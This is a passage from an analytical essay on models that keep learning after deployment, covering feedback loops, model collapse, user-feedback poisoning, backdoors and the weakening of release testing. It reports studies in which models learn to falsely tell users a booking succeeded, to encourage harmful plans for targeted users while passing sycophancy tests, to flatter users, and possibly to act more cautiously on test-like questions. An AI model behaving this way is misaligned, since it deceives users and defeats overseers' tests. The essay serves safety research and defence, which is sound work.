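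Retraining on all the data so far works even when no single stable model exists. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise. If the model is retrained on only the latest outcome, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while retraining on all outcomes so far brings the prediction toward one half. Outcomes can change this abruptly in practice, for instance when a school gives extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

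The theorem assumes the loss is bounded, and the results for gradient descent also assume it is convex, which a neural network's loss is not. The theorem also describes a random mixture of versions of the model, while a company like Cursor normally gives people the latest one.

A stable model can also be very bad. Suppose e = 1.2 in the video example, but predictions are limited to between 0 and 10. A prediction of 10 produces an average watch time of 13. Since 10 is the closest allowed value, the model is stable, with a squared error of 9 (not counting random variation between viewers). A prediction of 0 would produce an average of 1 and a squared error of only 1. The error increases with the prediction, so the only stable prediction is also the worst. Regret doesn't reveal this, because it scores the prediction of 0 against watch times near 13. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable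 models can have the highest possible loss, and they consider it an especially important open problem to find conditions that rule this out.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, also allows strong influence but assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the video example this part is the 1 in 1 + eθ, which might stand for the video's quality. Training adds a penalty of δθ² for large predictions, so retraining becomes

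θₜ₊₁ = (1 + eθₜ)/(1 + δ)

This converges whenever e lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With e = 1.2 and δ = 0.4, the prediction settles at 5, which is too low because the average watch time is then 7. But the prediction for a video of twice the quality would settle at 10, so the site would still rank the two correctly.

The ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the model has the same influence on every video. Suppose the video of quality 1 has e = 1.2 and the one of quality 2 has e = 0.4. Their predictions settle at 5 and 2, so the worse video ranks first. Under Hardt's equations, retraining still converges when influence is unequal, but it may not preserve the order. Even a correct ranking would be of limited use to a chatbot that has to state a fact or a probability.

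### Training on the model's own output

When people use a model to draft documents and code, later models may train on the results. Researchers worry that repeating this many times causes model collapse, in which models trained on generated text lose variety and quality.

Hardt calculates what happens when a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and the real ones by λ. If 90% of the text is generated, the gap falls to 35% of its original size after ten rounds. The gap still closes eventually if the share of real text shrinks towards zero, as long as the sum of those shares over all rounds grows without limit. If all of the text is generated, the model doesn't change.

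The calculation shows no collapse even when models train only on generated text, because it assumes that every model fits its data perfectly and that the data contain no sampling error. With a limited amount of text, rare things disappear by chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a certain phrase, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences from the model before it. The phrase has a 37% chance of being missing from the next training set. If it's missing, a model that copies the frequencies in its data will never use the phrase, and neither will any later model.

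Common features drift too. If half of the original sentences use British spelling, the typical deviation of that share from one half reaches about 40 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. By then, most chains of models will use one spelling almost exclusively.

Keeping the original text largely prevents this. Suppose each round adds 1,000 generated sentences to a pool that still contains the original 1,000 real ones, and every model trains on the whole pool. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the pool, so its sampling errors matter less. The typical deviation stays at or below about 2 points, no matter how many rounds follow. Hardt cites earlier studies that similarly found that training on generated text can lose parts of the original distribution, while fresh or accumulated real text can stabilize it.

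A growing pool also preserves old mistakes. In Hardt's calculation, when everything stays in the pool and 10% of each addition is real, the number of rounds must grow roughly a thousandfold to halve the gap. Training only on fresh text and the latest model's output, in the same proportions, halves the gap in seven rounds.

These results are about models that imitate generated text. With Cursor's Tab, programmers' reactions add information that the model didn't produce. The larger risk for such a system is that the model influences the reward.

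### What models learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, and each conversation got a positive or negative label based on the users' reactions. Training then made approved answers more likely, and the updated model held the next round of conversations.

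In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, modelled on therapy, users wanted support for harmful plans such as violence or drug use, and the model learned to encourage those plans. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the starting model had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also developed these behaviours.

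The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from the descriptions it received and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) were no different from the original model's.

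Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having a second language model filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model began to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

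The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. The conversations were also short, and the users didn't change between rounds. The model learned to exploit weaknesses the users already had, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether months of use would create new ones.

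Data from real people suggest that the pressure towards flattery varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analysed three collections of answers that people had compared in pairs. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid workers, 8.6 in votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers five countries. When the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

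This is evidence against the idea that people generally want flattery. It is only modestly reassuring about training on live users, though, because Chatbot Arena, which has the most natural voters of the three collections, also has the largest margin in a case where agreement does harm. And because the collections are fixed, they can't show how people's preferences would change after months with a more agreeable model.

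### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it was too sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI describes this as an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect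 of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. People who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

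In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The reward and the A/B test both measured immediate approval, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on each.

Meta has been more cautious about training on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement, but the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators, because users' reactions were noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta tried to predict five of these reactions, including "love" emojis and written complaints, but ended up relying on only two, a thumbs-up and whether the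 person continued the conversation. It used these two to select examples for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 19.4% on a measure of depth. The model also got better at following instructions, from 59.2% to 84.8%. Training on successive rounds of user data can therefore continue for many months without obvious failure. But higher engagement could mean that the conversations got better or that people found them harder to stop, and a week is too short to tell which.

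### How new is the loop?

A supporter of the continuity view can reply that none of this is specific to deployment-time learning. On-policy reinforcement learning has the same loop, and Perdomo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a case of performative prediction. Recommender systems have long trained on clicks that their own recommendations produced. A developer ran the GPT-4o update as a fine-tuning stage and tested it before release, yet users' ratings still probably contributed to the failure. In the video example, a prediction with e = 1.2 diverges whether the site retrains it hourly or yearly.

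This reply is right that the loop is old and that a series of ordinary fine-tuning stages can contain it. But results that assume a fixed source of data still fail from the first retraining on data that the model has influenced, even if a developer runs every stage. The relevant theory covers regret, performative prediction and recommender systems rather than single training runs.

Laboratory reinforcement learning is also an imperfect guide to learning from users. An automatic grader will give the same answer the same mark months later, and a researcher can restart the experiment, but users change between model versions and can't be reset. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it recovered the old weights but couldn't undo the conversations people had already had. Recommender systems are a closer match because they involve real people, but they choose among existing items, while a language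 model can write something new for each person.

A slow loop matters more when updates are frequent, because small changes compound. If e = 1.2 and each update moves the prediction 1% of the way to the new average, the prediction's distance from the stable value grows by 0.2% per update. After 5,000 updates, about a year for Tab, that distance would be roughly 22,000 times as large. A real system would stop far short of that because people's behaviour has limits, but the loop could still push it to those limits.

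Developers can try to measure the loop. In Hardt's model without a penalty, three successive versions are enough to calculate e. If their predictions are 1, 2.2 and 3.64, then e = (3.64 − 2.2)/(2.2 − 1) = 1.2. This works only if nothing else changed between versions, which is rarely true of real users. Another check, suggested by Li's analysis, is to compare two versions on the same old requests and then in a live A/B test. If B does better than A on the old requests but worse in the live test, as could happen with the email models, the developer should find out whether B's users have moved on to harder tasks before switching back to A.

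## What changes when users, not developers, choose the training data?

Some users reward bad answers because they like them. Others may do it to change what the model does for everyone else. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer's main protection against this is curation, which means choosing and editing the data before training starts.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned its models on a public mixture of 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of them (7%) on safety. A developer with such a dataset can search all of it for harmful examples and delete them. The developer can also compare examples with each other, so that thousands of near-copies would stand out, even out the number of examples for each task, and add safety data where there is too little. Software does most of this, because reading 2.15 million conversations at one minute each would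 take a person about 18 working years.

When examples arrive one at a time from strangers, software can still check each one, and the developer can still mix safety data into every update. Subramani and Arike, in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, imagine a small amount of character training before each day's release. Balancing the data gets harder because nobody knows what tomorrow's examples will cover, and comparing examples with each other gets harder still. If a pattern becomes visible only with the thousandth near-copy, the model has already learned from the other 999, and the developer has to return to an earlier checkpoint to undo that learning.

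Real systems are less extreme. Cursor, for example, can search a whole batch of training data before each update to Composer, but it has only a few hours to do so.

### Votes that change the model for everyone

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with an ordinary account, who can write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can upvote a false one when the model produces it. The researchers simulated 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them hostile, and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on all of it.

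They then gave the model a choice between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% with a stronger version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer would not have noticed the attack from that test.

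These figures overstate the danger to ordinary conversations. When the researchers asked open questions, the model gave its original answers about the animal and the news. Even with 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Code was more vulnerable, and 200 hostile examples were enough to make the model use a particular insecure setting in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing what it knows. The training method also mattered. With DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, the multiple-choice effect was only about 11%.

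Adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues argue that this happens because the hostile examples all push the weights the same way, while the ordinary ones are mostly about something else. Suppose each hostile example moves the weights by 0.01 in one direction, and each ordinary example moves them by 0.001, randomly in that direction or the opposite one. The 100 hostile examples move the weights by 1 in total, while the 10,000 ordinary ones mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net movement of about 0.1.

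A company therefore can't assume that heavy traffic will make an attacker's examples harmless. But the experiment was a single round of training on a prepared log, with no filter and no later updates that might have undone the damage. One hostile example in 100 is also a large share for a popular product. One version of Tab handled 25 million requests. If 200 of those were hostile, they would make up 1 in 125,000.

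### Poisoning by number, not by share

Poisoning means putting harmful examples into training data. Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether larger models are harder to poison.

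Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, in this case by writing gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Similarly, when they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed.

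If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, training that never ends favours a patient attacker. A filter that stops 99% of poisoned examples forces the attacker to submit 25,000 to get 250 through, which may be impossible before a single fine-tuning stage ends. If training continues indefinitely, an attacker who gets one example through each day reaches 250 in a little over eight months.

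This assumes the model doesn't forget the earlier examples. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. If the effect of each poisoned example halved every 30 days, an attacker adding one a day would never exceed the effect of about 44 fresh examples, and would need to add about six a day to reach the effect of 250. The pretraining result is less comforting, because the largest model was trained on only about one poisoned document per billion tokens and still learned the rule.

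The figure of 250 may not apply to other systems. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

Clean training can also hide a backdoor without removing it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) first poisoned supervised fine-tuning by altering about 90 of the examples that teach refusal, or 2% of them. The resulting models complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. A clean second stage of PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used a learned model of people's preferences as its reward, reduced compliance to nearly zero. Poisoning only the second stage, by altering 5% of the preference data, also had almost no effect. But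 poisoning both stages restored the backdoor in all but the smallest of the four models.

Someone who checked the effect of each stage's data separately could reasonably have called the threat negligible. A developer who updates a model several times a day therefore has to search the accumulated log as well as the latest batch. In the same study, a clean stage of DPO between the two poisoned ones largely suppressed the first backdoor, and the final stage couldn't revive it. Long runs of clean updates may offer similar protection, if the developer can tell that they are clean.

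Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO because there are no preference labels to poison when an automatic grader assigns the rewards. A system that takes its rewards from users, as Composer does, lacks this protection.

### Material that the developer left out

Developers can also filter pretraining data so that the model never learns certain things. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Even 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed taught the models little about the subject. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.

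However, the filtered models could still use the material when it was in their context. A second safeguard prevented this by disrupting the model's internal processing of the subject, but no combination of defences held when the model was both fine-tuned on the material and given it in context. An agent that searches the web can already put missing material into its context, and if it also learns from what it reads, it is in effect fine-tuned on that material too.

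Subramani and Arike conclude that filtering is unlikely to protect models that learn after deployment. That seems too strong to me for most products. A coding assistant might take years to see 300 million tokens on dangerous biology, and until then O'Brien and colleagues' finding gives some reason for confidence in filtering. But when learning has no planned end, the total can keep growing, so the developer would need to track how much of this material gets into the updates.

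Filtering may also be worthwhile because, as Subramani and Arike accept, early data shape how a model tends to behave. Tice and colleagues tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights, using scenarios in which an AI system must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful or deceptive one. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this to 31%. Leaving the text unfiltered but adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%.

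Part of the difference remained after both models received the same further training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This supports adding good examples more clearly than it supports filtering. Adding good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% bad choices after further training, compared with 13.2%), so these results don't show that early data matter most. If late data have that much influence, users' data, which come last, could have a lot too.

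### Defences at the point of update

The simplest defence is to check each conversation before the model trains on it and leave out anything suspicious. The user still gets an answer, but the weights don't change. If the system learns by saving notes, the filter can also check those notes, which are much easier to interpret than a change in the weights.

Many published defences against data poisoning need more than one example at a time. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Those that act before training pick suspicious examples out of a training set, so when data arrives as a stream, they can only search what has arrived so far. Developers can still use methods that reduce the effect of poisoned examples during training, or that use a small clean dataset to look for a backdoor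 afterwards, but they have to apply them repeatedly. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defences that work only on the data.

Another defence is to give each user a separate adapter and leave the shared weights alone. This is practical because adapters are small. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and an adapter with r = 16 adds 131,072, or 0.8%. A hostile user can then corrupt only their own copy. They can still train that copy to help them do harm, so the developer needs a filter as well. The bigger drawback is that users don't benefit from each other's corrections. A single programmer would also supply far too little data for a method like Composer's, which needs large batches.

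Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to keep shared learning while limiting how widely each change applies. Their method, SLIFT, splits a user's message into separate comments and has the original model sort them into three groups:

- A "Fix" is something every valid answer to the task must satisfy, such as a factual correction.
- A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as a request for an analogy about kitchens.
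- A "Null" is unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the task, and the model learns nothing from it.

A comment is a Fix if every valid answer to the task satisfies it, and a Spec if only some do. One adapter learns the Fixes as default behaviour. A second adapter determines from each new task and draft answer whether the answer needs refining. Qwen3-8B classified 19% of comments in real conversations as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls. By this count, a method that learns from whole messages risks turning many passing preferences into default behaviour.

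With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised the average score on new requests from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for a Ministral model with 14 billion weights. The hindsight method, which learns from the whole message, scored 49.6 with Qwen and 48.7 with Ministral. Sending Fixes and Specs through the same adapter lowered the Ministral model's score to 51.1, so some of the gain comes from keeping them apart. Results with real feedback were more modest, with the Ministral model gaining 3.8 points on following instructions and about one point in comparisons with the logged answers.

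SLIFT limits overgeneralization, but users may still be able to teach the model false information. A confident false correction has the form of a Fix, and the original model may lack the knowledge to reject it. Li and colleagues' main experiments include no hostile users and at most two rounds of updates. Users also share both adapters, so one person's preferences can affect the responses other people get.

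### Is this the problem of public fine-tuning services?

Companies already let customers supply training data, and Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The same attacks apply to learning from users, which supports the continuity view, because a poisoned example has the same effect on the weights wherever it comes from. But a fine-tuning service normally receives the whole dataset before training starts and gives the resulting model to the customer who sent it.

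Subramani and Arike emphasize the first of these differences, because an attacker who sends examples one by one is harder to catch. The second matters at least as much, because shared updates let one user affect other users. Both also apply to pretraining. Pretraining datasets are already too large for people to check, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies whether text that attackers plant on web pages survives collection and filtering.

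| Kind of training | Who supplies the data | Complete dataset before release | Who gets the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fine-tuning service | One customer | Yes | Usually that customer |
| Pretraining on web text | Strangers | Yes | Everyone |
| Deployment-time learning, one adapter per user | One user | No | That user |
| Deployment-time learning, shared weights | Strangers | No | Everyone |

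With shared weights, the closest precedent is therefore pretraining, and the continuity view is right that strangers' data have long shaped models that everyone uses. But someone who plants text on a web page may wait months for a model trained on it, and may never find out whether the text got through the filters. If a model were updated as often as Tab, an attacker could test the new version within two hours and adjust the next attempt. None of these poisoning experiments let the attacker do this, so they may underestimate how often attacks would succeed on a live system.

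## What happens to testing when updates alternate with use?

A release test is a set of evaluations that a new version must pass before users receive it. Its results are useful only if people use the same model the evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a government safety institute that receives a model from a developer, evaluates it and reports on the model's capabilities and risks. If the developer then releases the same weights, the report describes the released model until the next version replaces it.

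Frequent updates make an evaluation report go out of date sooner. Suppose an evaluation takes two weeks. At Composer's pace of one release every five hours, 67 newer versions would come out before the evaluators finished. Their report might still be mostly right, because consecutive versions may hardly differ, but the evaluators would need a reason beyond the test itself to believe that.

In the 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (slides updated February 2026), Stephanie Chan similarly argues that current evaluations assume a static model and cost too much to run continually. Chan adds that the severity of the problem may depend on the number of models and on how often and how much they update. In one of the talk's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

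Chan thinks some existing methods might still work. Classifiers can check a model's answers while people are using it, so they don't depend on an earlier test. Metamorphic testing checks that a model behaves consistently when something irrelevant changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. Testers can check this even after the laws change and their old list of right answers is obsolete. But the method misses consistent errors, such as a car ignoring every red light, day and night. Chan considers these methods insufficient on their own and notes that researchers have not yet applied them to continual learning.

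### The last-mover advantage

In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani and Arike argue that safety work has so far had a "last-mover advantage" because developers do safety training and testing after the other training, and then the weights stop changing.

The earlier example with two weights shows why a task benefits from being trained last. After each round of training, the model fits the latest task exactly and the other task only approximately. If safety is trained last, the model fits it exactly until learning from users begins. Safety is then an earlier task, and the model fits it only approximately.

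Testing, too, no longer comes after all the learning is done. Developers can now put a model through thousands of automatically generated scenarios before release. But if the model will keep learning for months afterward, evaluators would have to reproduce those months in advance to test what people will eventually use. Subramani and Arike think this is hard even when the system learns by saving notes. A developer could invent a memory bank as large as a real one, but imitating months of events in which each lesson led to the next is much harder. They are cautiously optimistic that ordinary tests will be enough for systems that learn in text and can't change too much.

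The advantage comes from doing safety training last, so a developer who added a coding stage after it would lose the advantage even before deployment. The developer could test the model again when that stage ended, but if learning continues indefinitely after deployment, there is no final version to test.

### Safe until the next update

Even a perfect test of one version of a model may reveal little about the next. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built "fragile" versions of two open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to pass standard tests and then misbehave after an update. The update was a single gradient step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. The researchers gave the ordinary versions the same update for comparison.

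The tests measured whether the models responded safely to harmful requests, answered trivia questions correctly, and withheld facts about invented authors, which stood in for private information. Each cell gives the score before and after the update.

| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers | Private facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% → 97.3% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0% → 0% |
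| Fragile Llama | 95.4% → 8.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0% → 100% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% → 80.9% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 12.5% → 15.0% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% → 4.4% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0% → 100% |

A developer who compared the two Mistral models before the update would have judged the fragile one safer.

Different examples from the same collection also triggered the failures, as did most updates on a second collection of instructions. Updates on mathematics problems had much less effect, and the fragile models still responded safely to 92.3% and 85.3% of harmful requests. When the researchers tried to build fragile models for an update step one tenth the size, the models either failed the tests before the update or didn't get worse after it. In a two-page summary, Bakman and colleagues report that the failure persists over hundreds of update steps, so a little more ordinary training doesn't repair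 it.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, no test of a model's answers can certify how it will behave after an update, no matter how many questions the test includes. Two models can give the same answer to every question and still have different weights, and the effect of the next update depends on the weights.

This shows that such models can exist. The ordinary models changed little after the same step, and Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces extreme fragility. They suspect it may produce milder forms, such as failures after many harmless updates. A developer who knows how a model was trained therefore has better grounds for trusting its next version than an outside evaluator who sees only its answers.

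Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifying a model requires examining its weights, its update rule or its behaviour after an update. Behaviour is probably the easiest to examine, since evaluators can apply trial updates to a copy and test the result. But the choice of trial data matters, because an evaluator who used only mathematics problems would have found little wrong with either fragile model.

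### The arithmetic of frequent releases

Suppose each update has an independent probability p of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such fault in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, the yearly chance depends heavily on the schedule:

| Schedule | Releases a year | Chance of at least one missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | 0.4% |
| Weekly | 52 | 5% |
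| Daily | 365 | 31% |
| Every five hours | 1,752 | 83% |

The 0.1% is an illustrative assumption. To keep the yearly chance at 0.4% with 1,752 releases, p would have to be about 1 in 438,000, even though the developer would have far less time for each test.

Faults may not be independent. If each bug always affected ten releases in a row, there would be only about 175 independent chances for a fault each year, and the 83% chance of at least one faulty version in a year would fall to 16%. But the expected number of faulty versions would still be about 1.75 a year, so a year with any faults would have about 11 faulty versions on average.

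Rolling back to an earlier version limits how long people use a faulty model. If each release removed any fault in the one before, people would spend an expected 8.8 hours a year with a faulty model on either the quarterly or the five-hour schedule, because faults would be more frequent on the five-hour schedule but would last five hours each instead of three months. But when a model learns from use, each update starts from the previous weights, so a fault can carry over until somebody notices it. If noticing a fault and rolling back takes a week, the expected time with a faulty model is about 12 days a year with releases every five hours, compared with 40 minutes for quarterly releases. Rolling back also discards a week of later updates, including the good ones.

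An update made every five hours probably changes the model much less than a quarterly one. If 438 small updates add up to one quarterly release, and risk is proportional to the size of the update, each small update has 1/438 of the quarterly release's risk. The yearly chance then returns to 0.4%, and frequency makes no difference. Some risks don't shrink with the size of the update, since a corrupted file or a wrong setting can ruin a release even when the developer meant to change very little.

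### Testing every checkpoint

Developers can still test every checkpoint before release, as Cursor does with Composer. Each version then goes through the same training, freezing, testing and release, only faster, and users receive only weights that have passed a test. On the continuity view, frequent updating requires nothing more. This process answers the objection that people use untested models, but it is unclear how good a test can be if the developer has to run it several times a day.

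Cost is one limit on how often a developer can test updates. If a thorough test costs $10,000, testing a release every quarter would cost $40,000 a year, and testing one every five hours would cost $17.5 million. A large company could pay that for one shared model, but not for a separate model for every customer. Some tests also can't go much faster no matter how much a developer spends, such as those in which experts try increasingly sophisticated ways to get help with a biological weapon.

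The developer will therefore probably use a shorter test, which is less likely to reveal rare faults. A fault that appears in one conversation in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of turning up in a test of 1,000 conversations. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 conversations. A developer could combine a short test for every checkpoint with a thorough one each month, but the thorough tests would cover only 12 of the year's 1,752 versions.

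Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative both warn that repeated testing can also make the results less trustworthy. A model that learns from all its conversations may also learn from tests, and it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. For example, it might become more cautious whenever a question is formal or looks like part of a systematic series. A developer can exclude its own test conversations from training, but outside evaluators who use ordinary accounts would have to identify themselves to have theirs excluded, which would also show the developer what they are testing.

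A developer can overfit to a test even if the model never trains on its questions. Suppose 100 versions would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, and the developer tests them on the same 1,000. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 83% by luck. A developer who keeps selecting versions this way will record progress that isn't real. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating each new version independently of the scores used to select it, and in the configuration that people will use, including its memory and tools. *RADE* (2026) suggests testing each update on both a fixed and a fresh set of requests, and counting how often consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or abstaining.

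Some harms take longer than five hours to appear. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most interactions are short. That is enough time to learn whether the programmer kept the edit, but not whether it contained a security flaw that someone will find months later. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback on these tasks will be clearer because it will be about a finished result, but much of it will arrive after the next version is out.

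The sycophantic GPT-4o had passed its tests, and its problem became clear only a few days after release. At Composer's pace, about ten newer versions would come out in two days, and the developer would have to work out which earlier one was safe to restore. If the harm took a month to appear, each user would have used up to 144 versions, and tracing the harm to one of them would be very hard.

If a developer compares each version only with the one before, small losses can also pass every test while adding up, as in the earlier example of 5,000 updates. If the test rejects a coding assistant only when its rate of editing drops by at least two percentage points, 40 successive drops of half a point all pass, and the rate falls by 20 points in just over eight days. Comparing each version with one from the previous month would reveal the decline.

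### Keeping a tested reference point

Several proposals keep one thoroughly tested version as a fixed reference. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a deployed model may drift from its tested state and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds the limit. Choosing how to measure drift is difficult. The distance between the weights is easy to calculate, but Bakman and colleagues' fragile models behaved completely differently after one small step. A limit on changes in behaviour would be more relevant, but measuring those changes requires more testing.

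*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the weights that guarantees the model's behaviour meets a chosen standard. The method searches for a region around the tested weights in which every setting provably meets that standard. If an update would leave the region, the method moves the weights back to a nearby point inside it.

For example, suppose a model's two tested weights are (1, 1), the input is (2, 3), and the output must stay above 4. If each weight can range from 0.9 to 1.1, the lowest possible output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.5, so every setting in that range passes. If an update proposes (0.7, 1.05), the computer raises the first weight to 0.9. The proposed weights would have given 4.55, which also passes, so the method can block harmless changes.

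For a neural network, the computer calculates how such ranges pass through each layer to find a worst case, then searches for the largest region whose worst case is still acceptable. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training data or the number of updates, so it still applies when users drive the training and the updates never end. It assumes that people's requests keep coming from the same source as the test questions, which may stop being true when people change how they use the model.

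The guarantee also needs a margin for sampling error. A developer who tests a model on 1,000 questions must prove that its error rate on them is at most about 6%, even in the worst case, to be 95% confident that its error rate on new questions is at most 10%.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on fairly small tasks, including classifying handwritten digits, photographs, hate speech and reviews in several languages. It often matched or beat other ways of preventing forgetting. But the calculated worst case becomes more pessimistic as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers of a very deep network may end up barely able to change. The developer also has to state the standard as something a computer can measure, such as accuracy. That is much harder for a requirement like not manipulating users.

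Companies could also use separate models for learning and for public use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a plausible future in which a company lets a model learn without limit internally, and releases snapshots only as fast as it can test them thoroughly. The public would again get a model that had passed the ordinary release test, but employees and trusted partners using the internal model would not. The company would also lose much of what Cursor gains from live users, because the public would no longer be responding to the version in training.

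*In-Cell Learning* confines updates to the rounding intervals of a released model and claims that rounding the updated weights always recovers the tested version. It doesn't claim that the released version's test results apply to the updated model, which can lose other abilities as it learns.

A saved copy of the original weights or a separate adapter would also make the tested version recoverable, but the intervals have the advantage of restricting what an update can do. In all sixteen runs that converged and had measurements of both versions, forcing an ordinary adapter's changes into the intervals reduced the damage to the model's performance on unrelated text.

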